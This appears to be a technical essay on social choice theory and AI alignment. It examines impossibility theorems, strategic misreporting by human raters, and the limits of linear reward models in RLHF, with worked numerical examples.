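Qiu also proves an impossibility theorem that does not depend on the sample being small. It covers issues with at least three outcomes and, in its simpler version, assumes a model that can produce every combination of rankings. Under these assumptions, no method based on sampled rankings can meet all three of these conditions with a probability that approaches 1 as the sample grows: it respects unanimous preferences, it ranks any two outcomes based only on how people rank those two, and it settles on one order for any two outcomes unless the population is evenly split between them. The proof divides the population into an odd number of equal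 blocs, with the members of each bloc sharing the same ranking. As the sample grows without limit, the method must produce a definite ranking, so it behaves like an ordinary voting rule with one voter per bloc, which Arrow's theorem rules out. The result therefore applies to idealized orderings only if Arrow's theorem does.

A stronger version of the theorem covers models that can't produce every combination, as long as one issue has three outcomes that the model can put in any order without changing its other answers. Some constraints rule out this free ordering. Qiu imagines a jury that thinks it unfair to punish a $5,000 burglary more harshly than a $50,000 one, so it can't rank the sentences for one burglar without considering the other. Such constraints can sometimes make the three conditions compatible, but they limit what the decision-maker can choose, and they don't change when the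 people whose preferences count reflect further.

### The cost of reaching agreement

A different argument from scarcity concerns how much communication alignment needs. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, models alignment as a conversation among N agents, some human and some artificial, about M objectives. Each objective assigns every possible state of the world a value between 0 and 1. The agents start with different information and prior beliefs, then exchange messages and update their beliefs. They agree when, for every objective, any two agents' expected values differ by at most ε, except with a small probability δ.

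The published version, *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), states the main result: for some objectives and prior beliefs, any method of communication needs at least on the order of

$$M N^2\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon}$$

bits. The idea behind the proof is simple. Suppose two agents each know a private number, and the objective depends on the sum. Neither can estimate the sum to within ε without learning the leading digits of the other's number, which takes about log(1/ε) bits. Nayebi counts this cost over every pair of agents and every objective.

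Perfect reasoning doesn't lower the bound, because the agents in the theorem already reason perfectly and have unlimited computing power. But a profile of idealized orderings doesn't require people to agree. People agree in Nayebi's sense when they expect the same value from a given function. Two people who know all the facts and still rank the outcomes differently have nothing left to tell each other, and the profile records both rankings. The bound is more relevant to Yudkowsky's original scheme, in which people influence each other as they develop.

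A process that computes the orderings must still get information about everyone. With 100 objectives, eight billion people and ε = 0.01, Nayebi's formula gives about 4 × 10²² bits, or five zettabytes, if we ignore the unknown constant. If one central process needed only log(1/ε) bits per objective from each person, with no exchange between pairs, the total would be about 660 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk. So the difficulty probably doesn't come from the number of people.

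Nayebi concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this depends on the number of objectives, M, because the bound grows only in proportion to M. If human values came down to a few thousand separate concerns, the bound would be large but manageable in practice. The task becomes intractable if M grows exponentially, for instance if every possible state of a complex world needs its own objective. Nayebi proposes agreeing on a short list of objectives and concentrating on the situations that matter most for safety. He also proves that agents with unlimited computing power can always reach agreement after a number of messages that grows polynomially in M and N, not exponentially.

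Agents with limited computing power do worse. In one of Nayebi's models, they learn about each other's beliefs by drawing random samples. If two agents differ only about a very rare state, they may need on the order of e^D samples to notice, where D is the number of possible states. For D = 50 that is about 5 × 10²¹. A finite process that worked out people's idealized orderings by sampling situations would have the same trouble with rare ones, though a process that understood why people want what they want might not need to sample. (Nayebi also gives an example in which two agents take more steps than there are atoms in the universe to reach a loose agreement. This figure comes from an upper bound for one method, so it doesn't show that every method is that slow.)

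*Position: The Complexity of Perfect AI Alignment* (2025) argues that no RLHF system can closely represent diverse values, keep the number of samples and computations polynomial, and withstand manipulation and changed circumstances all at once. It defines representation using a value function for each person that scores whole policies. A policy gives a response, or a lottery over responses, for every prompt, so any trained language model is a policy. If we had everyone's idealized ordering of policies, we wouldn't need to estimate these preferences from samples, though computing the orderings would still take resources. Like Nayebi's bounds, the claim concerns how much work it takes to find out what people want. It doesn't show that their considered wishes are impossible to combine.

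### One developer, three prompts

Even when a developer has only her own preferences to satisfy, comparing responses can fail to show which model she prefers. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) illustrates this with two models and three prompts. Model A corrects a dangerous error in a medical answer, and Model B gives slightly better-written answers to the other two prompts. The developer values the medical correction at 100 and each improvement in style at 0.2, so she strongly prefers Model A. But when she compares the responses to each prompt, A wins once and B wins twice.

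Now add a second developer, who runs a writing tutor and hardly cares about medical questions.

| Prompt | Preferred response | First developer's gain | Second developer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical question | Model A's | 100 | 0.1 |
| First question of style | Model B's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Second question of style | Model B's | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Preferred model | | A | B |

The two developers give the same answer on every prompt, however often we ask, so an algorithm that receives only these answers must choose the same model for both, and that model will be wrong for one of them. Whitfill and Slocum's Theorem 4.1 shows that, in general, no algorithm that uses only ordinal comparisons of responses can pick the most preferred feasible model for every set of feasible models and every preference. Their proof needs only two prompts and two preferences that rank the responses to each prompt the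 same way but weigh the prompts differently.

The theorem needs a trade-off between prompts, meaning that no feasible model gives the preferred response to all three. If one did, both developers would choose it, and the comparisons would be enough to identify it. Whitfill and Slocum show that such trade-offs occur in practice. They followed 100 test examples through a run of direct preference optimization and found that the fit to the preference data improved on average but got worse on 27 percent of the prompts.

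Noise is an unreliable substitute for the missing weights. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and nearly everyone prefers correct medical advice to dangerous advice. Both pairs have win rates close to 100 percent, so the Bradley-Terry model treats the two improvements as equally large. Most data sets also compare each pair only once, which is not enough to estimate its win rate.

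Whitfill and Slocum instead asked five raters how much they would pay to replace one response with another, and collected over 25,000 such judgments. Raters reported that stating an amount took them 6 to 10 percent longer than choosing a winner. Whitfill and Slocum then trained one model on the amounts and another on the choices alone, and tested how well each predicted unseen amounts. The model trained on amounts had a 56 percent lower mean squared error. It had an advantage because only it had learned from amounts, but it would not have predicted so much better if the amounts had been arbitrary. No money changed hands, so the amounts reflect only what raters said they would pay.

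A smaller experiment tests the theorem's point more directly. Its two models differed on only three prompts, so it was practical to ask raters which whole model they preferred. Training on the amounts selected the preferred model in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for training on choices. In a larger training run on the collected judgments, the two methods produced the preferred response about equally often (51.6 and 51.1 percent of the time). The gap widened to 56.7 versus 52.8 percent when Whitfill and Slocum weighted each prompt by the amount at stake. Training on the amounts improved the model's responses where the raters cared more, but not in general.

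### Prompts as voters

*The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training* (Zhao, Dai and Awasthi, 2025) measures how large the resulting loss can be. In its model, a language model first learns a set S of strategies, such as answering directly or checking each step. Later training only changes which strategy it uses for each prompt. The developer has unlimited, error-free comparisons of any two strategies on any prompt, and can request new ones during training.

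They then treat each prompt as a voter and each strategy as a candidate in an election. A prompt "ranks" the strategies by how good a response each of them produces. Their smallest example has three prompts and three strategies. With illustrative numbers filled in, it looks like this:

| | Strategy A | Strategy B | Strategy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility on prompt 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Utility on prompt 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
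| Utility on prompt 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 |
| Total utility | 2 | 1 | 2.7 |
| Borda count (strategies beaten, summed over prompts) | 4 | 2 | 3 |

If the language model can't tell these prompts apart, it must use one strategy for all of them. Strategy C is clearly the best choice because it never fails, but on each prompt some other strategy does slightly better. RLHF follows the Borda count and picks A. Following the majority of prompts would also pick A, because A beats C on two of the three.

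Something like this may happen when language models learn to reason. Zhao and colleagues argue that backtracking, in which a model stops to question its own work, is a strategy like C because it takes longer and is often unnecessary but catches errors. For each of 50 problems in mathematics and reasoning, they took two correct answers, one with backtracking and one without, and asked another language model to act as the rater. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a large majority of cases. Each of these judgments is reasonable, since the shorter of two correct answers is usually better to read. But training on them would discourage backtracking, which prevents mistakes on other problems.

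By Theorem 3.3, for any such language model and any training algorithm, there is some utility function for which the best achievable average utility is at least on the order of √|S| times what the algorithm achieves. With 10,000 strategies, this is a factor of about a hundred, up to a constant. The proof resembles the example of factions with different favourites, with groups of prompts instead of people. It sorts the prompts into groups that the language model can't treat very differently, however training adjusts it, and then assigns utilities so that different groups need different strategies. The loss again comes from a forced trade-off between groups, and the comparisons don't reveal which group has the most to gain. The theorem applies when there are many more prompts than strategies or internal representations, so that the language model can't learn the best strategy for each prompt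 separately.

All the utilities in this model can belong to one person, so the loss would remain even if people's values converged. Some kinds of informative noise don't remove it either. Zhao and colleagues consider raters who choose between two responses with probabilities proportional to their utilities, so that a response worth 2 beats one worth 1 two-thirds of the time. Multiplying all the utilities on one prompt by a hundred changes none of these probabilities, so the noise contains no information about how much the prompt matters. The loss can then be of order |S|, even larger than before, though the two results are not quite comparable, because Theorem 3.3 still holds when the utilities on each prompt add up to 1, while the result about noise doesn't impose that limit.

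A little information about how strong preferences are helps a great deal. Zhao and colleagues cite a voting rule that keeps the loss below a constant factor, and the number of questions it needs about preference strength grows only with the square of the logarithm of |S|. They suggest that raters could flag especially bad responses or say how much better one response is than another.

### Ranking parts and ranking wholes

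Neither paper discusses idealized orderings, so the following argument is an inference from their proofs. Suppose one person's idealized ordering ranks whole policies. We can find the best policy that a developer can build by going down the list until we reach a feasible one, without knowing how strongly the person prefers it. The two developers in the medical example give identical answers about responses, but their orderings of whole models differ because one ranks Model A first and the other ranks Model B first. In the example with three strategies, someone who ranks policies puts "always use C" above "always use A". Neither impossibility claim therefore transfers to a single person's idealized ordering of whole policies.

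Both problems return if idealization improves only her judgments of separate cases. Yudkowsky's example of Fred and the diamond concerns a single choice between two boxes, and a natural way to idealize someone's wishes would be to correct such choices one at a time. Suppose a fully informed adviser tells the developer which response to prefer for each prompt. The adviser would correct her mistakes about medicine and style. But in the medical example she has made no mistakes, so the record would still be one win for A and two for B. More knowledge can't fix this, because she is never asked how to trade one prompt off against another.

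Ranking complete outcomes is also not enough if we don't know which outcome a policy will lead to. Suppose two people both rank a good outcome above a middling one and the middling one above a bad one. One may prefer the middling outcome for certain, while the other prefers an even chance of the good or the bad one. They rank the outcomes the same way but want different policies. The mathematics behind Whitfill and Slocum's result suggests a parallel with this case, because they adapt it from the theory of choice under uncertainty, replacing unknown states of the world with prompts. Their result stops applying only if an idealized ordering ranks uncertain prospects as well as certain outcomes.

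An ordering that does this can also show how much more a person values one improvement than another. If the first developer is indifferent between a model that always makes one of the improvements in style and a model that corrects the medical error once in 500 times, the correction must be worth 500 times as much to her. Whitfill and Slocum prove that under standard axioms, an ordering of all policies, including those that choose responses at random, determines every such ratio. But the ratios can't be used to compare one person's values with another's, so the problem of combining different people's preferences remains.

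### The size of an ordering of wholes

This escape works only if somebody could have such an ordering. With 100 prompts and two possible responses to each, a rater has 100 pairs of responses to compare, but there are 2¹⁰⁰ policies (about 10³⁰) to order, not counting those that use lotteries. No person or computer could list them all in order. Whitfill and Slocum remark that a rater might take weeks to decide which of just two commercial language models she prefers.

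Nobody has to write out the whole list if a short rule generates it. Under the axioms that Whitfill and Slocum use, a policy's value is the sum of its values on each prompt. For 100 prompts, 100 numbers, each measuring what is at stake on one prompt, therefore determine the ranking of all 10³⁰ policies. To find these numbers, we could take the most important prompt as a yardstick and ask, for each of the other 99, what chance of an improvement on the yardstick prompt would be worth as much as a guaranteed improvement on this one. Seven well-chosen comparisons narrow each answer to within one percentage point, for a total of about 700. At two weeks per comparison, a human rater would need 27 years. A process that simulated her reflection might be faster, but a real system faces vastly more than 100 prompts, so the problem of scale that Nayebi describes returns.

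The short rule also assumes that the value of a response to one prompt doesn't depend on the responses to others. Many considered preferences violate this assumption. A person may want two similar defendants to receive the same sentence and care much less whether it is lenient or strict. The axioms rule out this preference. In Whitfill and Slocum's framework, a policy that tosses a separate coin for each defendant counts as an even mixture of "both lenient" and "both strict", and also as an even mixture of the two unequal treatments, so equal and unequal treatment must be equally good on average. Allowing each pair of prompts to interact would add 4,950 numbers to the original hundred, which is still manageable. If every combination of prompts could have its own effect on the value, there would be no short rule.

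Knowing that a short rule exists doesn't tell us its weights. A process with finite resources would probably build a person's ordering from judgments about particular cases. It would then need to find out how much each case matters to her, either by asking how strong her preferences are or by asking her idealized self to compare some whole policies. If it gave every case the same weight, it would still produce a complete ordering without cycles, but it would rank Model B above Model A for the developer who cares most about the medical error.

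## Raters who misreport

Raters who rank every option and make no mistakes can still mislead if they have a reason to lie. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons reproduces the Borda count, which gives raters such a reason. Suppose three raters rank four options. An option earns three points for each first place, two for each second and one for each third. Two raters rank the options a, b, c, d, and the third ranks them b, a, c, d. The third rater can make b win by claiming to rank a last.

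| Third rater's report | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, a, c, d (honest) | 8 | 7 | 3 | 0 | a |
| b, c, d, a (false) | 6 | 7 | 4 | 1 | b |

She helped b only by moving its main rival below two options she likes less. She had already ranked b first, so its own points did not change. Shah uses the same trick in his lecture slides on voting, where he also includes the reply from Borda, the rule's 18th-century advocate, that his scheme was "only for honest men".

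### Rules that nobody can manipulate

A rule is strategy-proof if nobody ever gains by misreporting, whatever her preferences are and whatever the others report. A rule that always follows the same person is strategy-proof, and so is one that ignores everybody. Majority voting between two options is too, because voting for the option you like less can never help you. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem applies to rules that use ranked ballots to pick a single winner without chance. If such a rule has three or more possible outcomes, it is strategy-proof only if it always gives one particular person her favourite among them.

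Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite proved this independently. Gibbard's version covers all game forms, which are procedures, with or without ballots, whose outcome depends on what people do. A dominant strategy is an action that serves a person at least as well as any other, no matter what everybody else does. Gibbard proved that only trivial game forms give every player a dominant strategy for every preference she might have. A game form is trivial if it has at most two possible outcomes or a dictator. Vlek, in *Allan Gibbard*, defines a dictator as a player who can bring about any possible outcome through her own action.

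Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, examined rules that turn ranked ballots into a lottery over the options. He called such a rule strategy-proof if an honest ballot maximizes the voter's expected utility for every set of utilities that fits her ranking. Every such rule is a random mixture of unilateral rules, which use only one fixed voter's ballot, and duple rules, which can only choose between two fixed options. Examples include drawing a ballot at random and electing its top choice, or drawing two options at random and holding a majority vote between them. Gibbard called these schemes unattractive.

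Adding a Pareto condition narrows the choice of rules further when there are at least three options. If the rule must never elect an option that everybody ranks below some other option, it has to be a lottery over dictators. If the rule must never choose a lottery when everybody would prefer a different one, a single dictator has to decide.

### What one dishonest rater can do

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) applies these ideas to AI training. In its model, each of k raters values an output by a weighted sum of its features. Each rater labels a fixed set of pairs, with Bradley-Terry noise, and may answer as if she had different weights. The developer wants the policy with the highest average utility.

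Existing methods reward such lies. Suppose one rater cares only about the first of two features and the other only about the second. Output a has half a unit of each feature, while b has three quarters of a unit of the first and none of the second. If both raters answer honestly, a wins with a total utility of 1 to b's 0.75. If the first rater pretends to dislike the second feature as much as she likes the first, a's apparent total falls to 0.5. Output b then wins, which raises her true utility from 0.5 to 0.75. The lie works here against a method that maximizes total utility, and in a similar example it works against one that maximizes the utility of the worst-off rater.

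A rater who misreports can gain far less than the other raters lose. Suppose ten raters value a at 1 and b at 0, while an eleventh values a at 0 and b at 0.01. The eleventh claims to care intensely about a feature of b that nobody actually cares about. If the method's scale lets her claim a utility of 11 for b, then b wins and total utility falls from 10 to 0.01. This example, simplified from one by Kleine Buening and colleagues, depends on the honest raters' preferences being weak compared with what the scale allows, so that one exaggerated report can outweigh all of theirs combined.

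### The cost of strategy-proofness

Kleine Buening and colleagues' main negative result is that, with k raters, any strategy-proof method can fall short of the best average utility by at least (k − 1)/k in a case where that best average is close to 1. The method then achieves at most 1/k of the best average, or a tenth with ten raters.

The proof treats voting as a special case of RLHF. Each option gets its own feature, so raters can rank the options in any order. A rater's favourite is worth 1 to her, her second choice almost as much, and everything else almost nothing. A strategy-proof training method would give us a strategy-proof voting rule, which must have a dictator or at most two possible outcomes. If there is a dictator, everyone else might rank her favourite last and her second choice first. The rule would then pick her favourite, which is worth 1 to her and almost nothing to anyone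 else, over her second choice, which is worth nearly 1 to all k raters. If only two outcomes are possible, everyone might rank both near the bottom, and either outcome would then lose nearly all the available utility.

This argument covers deterministic rules. But Bradley-Terry raters answer partly at random, so even a deterministic method turns their preferences into a lottery over policies. For lotteries, Kleine Buening and colleagues cite a 1978 sequel by Gibbard and describe the strategy-proof rules as mixtures of dictators, which pick one rater's favourite, and duples, which choose between two fixed options. They construct a case with many options in which each rater has a different favourite but all share the same second choice. Dictators never pick the shared option, and duples rarely do, because it is seldom one of their two.

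But unilateral rules don't have to be dictatorial. *Truthful Approximations to Range Voting* (Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen, 2013) gives the example of tossing a coin between one voter's top two options. This rule is strategy-proof, and in the case just described it picks the shared second choice half the time. With ten raters, it achieves about 55 percent of the best total rather than 10 percent. For ranked ballots, the proof can be repaired with a harder case in which each rater has many private favourites, all nearly equal in value, and the shared option is just below them.

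A larger gap concerns strength of preference, which RLHF methods can also learn. Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen point out that Gibbard's 1978 theorem does not cover rules in which people report their utilities directly, and that in 2013 nobody had fully described the strategy-proof ones. With three options, many voters and each person's utilities scaled from 0 to 1, one strategy-proof rule of this kind guarantees more than 66 percent of the highest possible total utility, while no strategy-proof rule based on rankings can guarantee more than 64.1 percent.

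The 1/k limit also can't hold for lotteries when there are few options. Picking one of three options uniformly at random is strategy-proof, and if no rater has negative utilities, it achieves on average at least a third of the highest possible total utility, even with a thousand raters.

With at least as many options as raters, a different argument does establish the ratio, provided that some people may have far more at stake than others. Let each of the k raters care about a different option and nothing else. As with the ten factions and their different favourites, any lottery gives at least one of these options a chance of no more than 1/k. Now suppose that everyone except that option's supporter has only a thousandth as much at stake. Dividing a person's utilities by a thousand doesn't change which lotteries she prefers. A strategy-proof rule therefore can't respond to the change, except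 where she is indifferent between lotteries, or she would gain by exaggerating or understating her stakes. So the lottery stays the same, and the option that accounts for nearly all the utility still has at most a 1/k chance. (This establishes the ratio but not the gap of (k − 1)/k, because average utility is now low whatever the rule does.)

### A median for each feature

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the theorem by restricting the problem. Their method estimates each rater's weights separately, with a margin of error, and takes the median weight for each feature. It then picks the policy that does best if the true weights are as unfavourable as the margins allow.

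The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. If five people set a thermostat to the median of their requests, and the median is 20 degrees when you want 22, asking for 30 changes nothing. The method extends this protection to many features by assuming that the developer can adjust each one independently. It then raises a feature as far as possible if its median weight is positive and lowers it as far as possible if the weight is negative, so the raters in effect hold a separate majority vote on each feature. Real outputs often violate the independence assumption, since a chatbot can't, for example, make an answer both as short and as complete as possible.

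If the weights are known exactly, the method is strategy-proof. Otherwise, with n comparisons per rater and d features, the two guarantees are roughly

$$\text{gain from lying}\lesssim\kappa\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}},\qquad \text{loss of average utility}\lesssim\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}+\kappa^{*}k\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}}$$

where κ and κ* measure how well the comparisons cover the relevant policies, and constants and logarithms are left out. More comparisons reduce the incentive to lie. But because of the factor k, the number of comparisons per rater must grow faster than the square of the number of raters for the loss to vanish.

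The term √(d/k) relies on the median weight approaching the average as raters are added. Kleine Buening and colleagues claim in their proof that this happens for every distribution without heavy tails, but it fails for lopsided ones. If 51 percent of raters mildly want more of a feature and 49 percent strongly want less, the median weight is positive, matching the result of a noiseless vote, while the average is negative. The guarantee needs something like the symmetry that Aouad and colleagues assume.

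### When nobody reports

Idealized orderings are computed rather than reported, so raters can't misreport them. The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is still true of the Borda count. If the third rater's idealized ordering had been b, c, d, a, then b would have won, but she can't make b win by lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* distinguishes between using an aggregation rule as a voting method and using it to evaluate outcomes for society. Strategy-proofness matters for a voting method because voters choose what to write down. Raters don't choose their computed orderings, so the claim that alignment must sacrifice welfare to get honest reports doesn't apply to idealized values.

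Strategy-proofness might still be worth requiring for some other reason. It implies two properties that Gibbard defines. The first is that moving an option up in someone's ranking never lowers its chance of winning. This is just as sensible for computed orderings, and the Borda count satisfies it. The second is that if a set of options occupies the top places in someone's ranking, the set's total chance doesn't depend on how she orders the options below it. Under this property, the third rater's view of a, c and d could not affect b's chance, because her top set contains only b. But if she really ranks a second, a is a good compromise, and a rule should be able to use that fact when nobody can fake it.

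Giving up strategy-proofness does not recover all the lost utility. In Kleine Buening and colleagues' example where raters have different favourites but the same second choice, the Borda count selects that second choice if there are at least three raters. In the example with unequal stakes, a loss by a factor of k is still possible, because orderings don't show who has the most at stake.

### People who change themselves or their numbers

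A computed ordering still depends on the person, who can change. Before the extrapolation begins, the third rater might train herself to despise a. If she succeeds, b wins, which is her favourite both before and after the change. Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies if people can give themselves any ordering they like, because the actions in a game form can include changing one's own brain. Keeping their ordering unchanged can then be the best policy for everybody, whatever their preferences and whatever others do, only if there is a dictator or at most two outcomes are possible. If people can change their orderings only in limited ways, the theorem no longer guarantees that anyone could gain by doing so.

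Reflection may also undo the change, because the rater's idealized self would know that she learned to despise a for tactical reasons and might put it back in second place. Whether she would depends on the extrapolation process, not on any theorem about voting. A simpler defence is to base the orderings on people as they were before they heard of the plan, if enough information about their earlier selves survives. This would also work against roystgnr's self-modifier, who inflates her own utilities, though inflating them has no effect on a rule that uses only orderings.

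People could also influence the result by creating more voters. Suppose ten people decide by picking one person's ordering at random. No individual can gain by lying, but someone who makes nine copies of herself before the draw raises her chance of being picked from 10 percent to about 53 percent. Gibbard's 1977 theorem doesn't address this, because it assumes a fixed number of voters. His 1973 theorem could treat copying as an action by one of the original ten, but it concerns only whether each person has a dominant strategy. A rule could meet that condition even if everyone's dominant strategy were to make as many copies as possible. A theorem about this danger would have to compare a rule's results for populations of different sizes. Copies could share their original's single vote, but it is harder to justify making children share a parent's vote, because they are people in their own right.

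### Designers who choose the procedure

Whoever designs the procedure can influence the outcome without changing anyone's ordering. The three voting rules that Conitzer and colleagues apply to their 23 people each elect a different option, so a designer who has seen the orderings can get any of the three outcomes by choosing the rule, and can still defend that rule as a reasonable one. The designer can also choose how long people reflect and which information they get first, which matters if a person has several possible idealized orderings.

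The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem takes the rule as given, so it doesn't limit a designer who chooses the rule. If several designers vote or bargain over the choice, their procedure is a game form, and Gibbard's 1973 theorem applies to them. For a single designer, a useful result would show how much she can gain by choosing among acceptable rules. She can gain much less if she must commit to a rule before anyone computes the orderings, though she may still guess how they will turn out.

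### Delegates who bargain

In a moral parliament, simulated delegates make the decision. *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021) develops this idea, originally Nick Bostrom's, for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates negotiate, and may trade votes on one issue for votes on another, before each casts a single vote. An option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without the bargaining, this would be the same as picking one delegate's ballot at random.

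Bargaining can avoid the waste that such a draw allows. Suppose two equally large blocs each value their own favourite at 1, the other bloc's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.9. If everyone votes for their own favourite, each bloc expects 0.5, but a deal to vote for the compromise gives both 0.9. By Gibbard's 1977 theorem, no strategy-proof rule without a dictator can always avoid such waste if it is based on ranked ballots. But bargaining also gives each bloc a reason to bluff. A bloc that pretends to value the compromise at only 0.4 may extract a concession on another issue in return for its votes.

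Existing theorems already show that delegates can face such incentives. The 1973 theorem covers bargaining without chance. The 1978 sequel, as Filos-Ratsikas and Miltersen describe it, covers procedures that use chance as long as each participant has a finite number of possible moves. But the theorems assume that participants do whatever serves their preferences, and a designer can build delegates who don't. Newberry and Ord suggest that a stipulation about the delegates could sidestep the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem. They do something similar to keep a fringe option from winning by luck. The delegates believe that a lottery will decide, but the option with the most votes wins.

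Misleading delegates about how their votes are counted is harmless when they are imaginary spokesmen for moral theories. It is harder to justify in a parliament of idealized selves, such as the one in crazy88's post, because idealized selves are supposed to have full information, including how the votes are counted. If a bloc of 60 delegates out of 100 knows that the most votes win, it has no need to bargain with the other 40. To keep the incentive to compromise, the designer would have to hold a real lottery, and an outcome that almost everyone rejects would occasionally win. If the decision is about something divisible, she could divide it instead. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant describe this approach for donations in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, where a donor splits her money in proportion to her confidence in the theories that recommend each charity.

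## Limits set by the form of the reward model

The form of a reward model limits which collective rankings it can represent. For example, a model that scores each answer by multiplying its length by a constant can only rank answers from longest to shortest, if the constant is positive, or from shortest to longest, if it is negative. These are two of the six possible rankings of a short, a medium and a long answer, a limit that Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026) illustrate with three points on a line in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*. The model can't rank the medium answer first, even if everybody likes it best.

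Everyone in this example is accurate, honest and in agreement, but the reward model still cannot give the medium answer the highest score, however much data it gets. It could if it used the square of the length as a second feature.

### Linear social choice

Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, study what happens when a function of this simple kind must hold the preferences of many people. They describe each option c by a list of d numbers, its feature vector x_c. A parameter vector θ gives each feature a weight, and the reward is the inner product of the two:

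$$r_\theta(c)=\langle\theta,x_c\rangle=\theta_1x_{c,1}+\dots+\theta_dx_{c,d}$$

Ge and colleagues assume that each person ranks the options by their own linear reward, whose weights nobody observes. The collective ranking must also come from a linear reward. A linear reward corresponds to a reward model in which training adjusts only the last layer and leaves the underlying language model unchanged.

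A linear reward model with two features can produce only a small fraction of the possible rankings when there are many options. Each ranking depends only on the direction of the weight vector. As that direction turns through a full circle, each pair of options swaps places twice, so the model can produce at most m(m − 1) rankings of m options. That is at most 12 of the 24 possible rankings of four options, and 380 of the 2.4 quintillion possible rankings of twenty.

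Ge and colleagues test two axioms, the Pareto condition and pairwise majority consistency. The second requires the rule to choose the ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, if such a ranking exists and a linear reward can produce it.

Their Theorem 3.1 covers rules that choose θ to minimize a total loss,

$$\sum_{a\neq b}n_{a\succ b}\;\ell\big(r_\theta(b)-r_\theta(a)\big)$$

where n counts the people who rank a above b, and ℓ is a penalty that depends on how far b's reward exceeds a's. The Bradley-Terry model uses ℓ(x) = ln(1 + eˣ). The theorem requires that ℓ is somewhere lower than at zero, since otherwise giving every option the same score would be optimal. It also requires that ℓ is either convex and never decreasing, or strictly convex. Every such rule violates both axioms for some profile. The rule receives everyone's complete ranking without any noise, so replacing raters'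 clicks with idealized orderings doesn't remove the problem.

### A unanimous preference that the fit reverses

The published proof uses six options, but Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) point out in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* that four are enough. Here is a numerical version for three people and the Bradley-Terry loss.

| Option | Features | Score for each of two people, weights (1, 2) | Score for the third person, weights (−1, 0) | Fitted reward |
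|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (2, 1) | 4 | −2 | 0.87 |
| b | (1, 1) | 3 | −1 | 0.54 |
| c | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| c′ | (−0.01, 0.01) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.001 |

All three people rank c′ above c, but the fitted reward ranks c above c′. This also violates pairwise majority consistency, because the first two people's weights produce the ranking a, b, c′, c, which agrees with every majority.

The proof starts with a, b and c, which the majority and the minority rank in opposite orders. These options lie far apart, so the comparisons between them largely determine the fitted weights, which come out at about 0.33 and 0.21. The proof then adds c′ very close to c, in a direction that everybody likes but that the fitted weights count as a loss. Because the two options are so close, their rewards differ very little whatever the weights are. Correcting their order would barely reduce the total loss, so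 the weights hardly move. (Ge and colleagues copy all three options, and one weight vector in their proof is wrong, but Nasipuri and colleagues note that the error can be corrected.)

Hollender and Kraiczy compare this to a limited budget. If everyone agreed on everything, the rule could reduce the loss indefinitely by making the weights larger. When people disagree, large weights incur a heavy penalty for every person on the losing side. Comparisons between distant options then have the most influence on how the rule uses its budget. Hollender and Kraiczy show that the same reversal can happen with only one person if the developer fixes the length of the weight vector.

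The reversed preference in the table does little harm, because by everyone's own scores the difference is only 0.01, while the gaps between a, b and c are at least 1. But this doesn't excuse the violation, because someone who has only the orderings can't tell that the harm is small.

### Which failures come from the form

A linear reward can respect unanimity. The three people's weight vectors add up to (1, 4), which gives c′ a reward of 0.03 and c a reward of 0. This works in general, because if everyone's weights give one option a higher score than another, the summed weights do too. Orderings don't determine how to scale one person's weights relative to another's, but any positive scaling respects unanimous preferences.

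The Pareto violation needs both a restricted reward function and a loss that trades one comparison off against another. The Bradley-Terry loss alone doesn't cause it. When each option can have any score, fitting with this loss ranks options by their Borda count. If everyone ranks one option above another, the first beats more options in every person's ranking, so it has the higher count.

The majority axiom is different, because the Borda count violates it even when the form of the reward model is unrestricted. Suppose three of five people rank a, b, c and two rank b, c, a. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Borda count puts b first, with 7 points to 6 for a and 2 for c. A more flexible reward model would reproduce this failure exactly.

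A developer could change the loss so that it penalizes only disagreement with majorities. Ge and colleagues prove that this satisfies pairwise majority consistency for nearly any loss that never decreases. They also prove that every linear rule that uses only the majority's preference between each pair of options violates the Pareto condition for some profile. This violation depends on the linear form. Nasipuri and colleagues describe a reweighted Bradley-Terry loss by Xiao and co-authors that also uses majorities but places no restriction on the rewards, and it satisfies both axioms. It reproduces the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat by majority.

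A linear reward can fail to rank a compromise first even when a majority prefers it to each alternative. In an example from Ge and colleagues with three features, each of three people cares almost entirely about a different feature. Six options each have one unit, positive or negative, of a single feature, and a seventh has a quarter of a unit of all three. Each person ranks the option with a full unit of their own feature first and the mixed option second, so the mixed option beats every other option by majority. No linear reward can rank it first, because its reward is a quarter of the sum of the three feature weights. That is at most three quarters of the largest weight in absolute value, and one of the single-feature options has a reward equal to that absolute value.

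Pairwise majority consistency imposes no constraint here, because no linear reward can produce the majority ranking, but the Pareto condition still applies. In a larger version with nine options and five people, some option must again rank above the mixed one. For each option that could do so, Ge and colleagues construct a profile with the same majorities in which everybody prefers the mixed option. A rule that uses only the majorities must give the same ranking for all these profiles, so it violates the Pareto condition on at least one of them.

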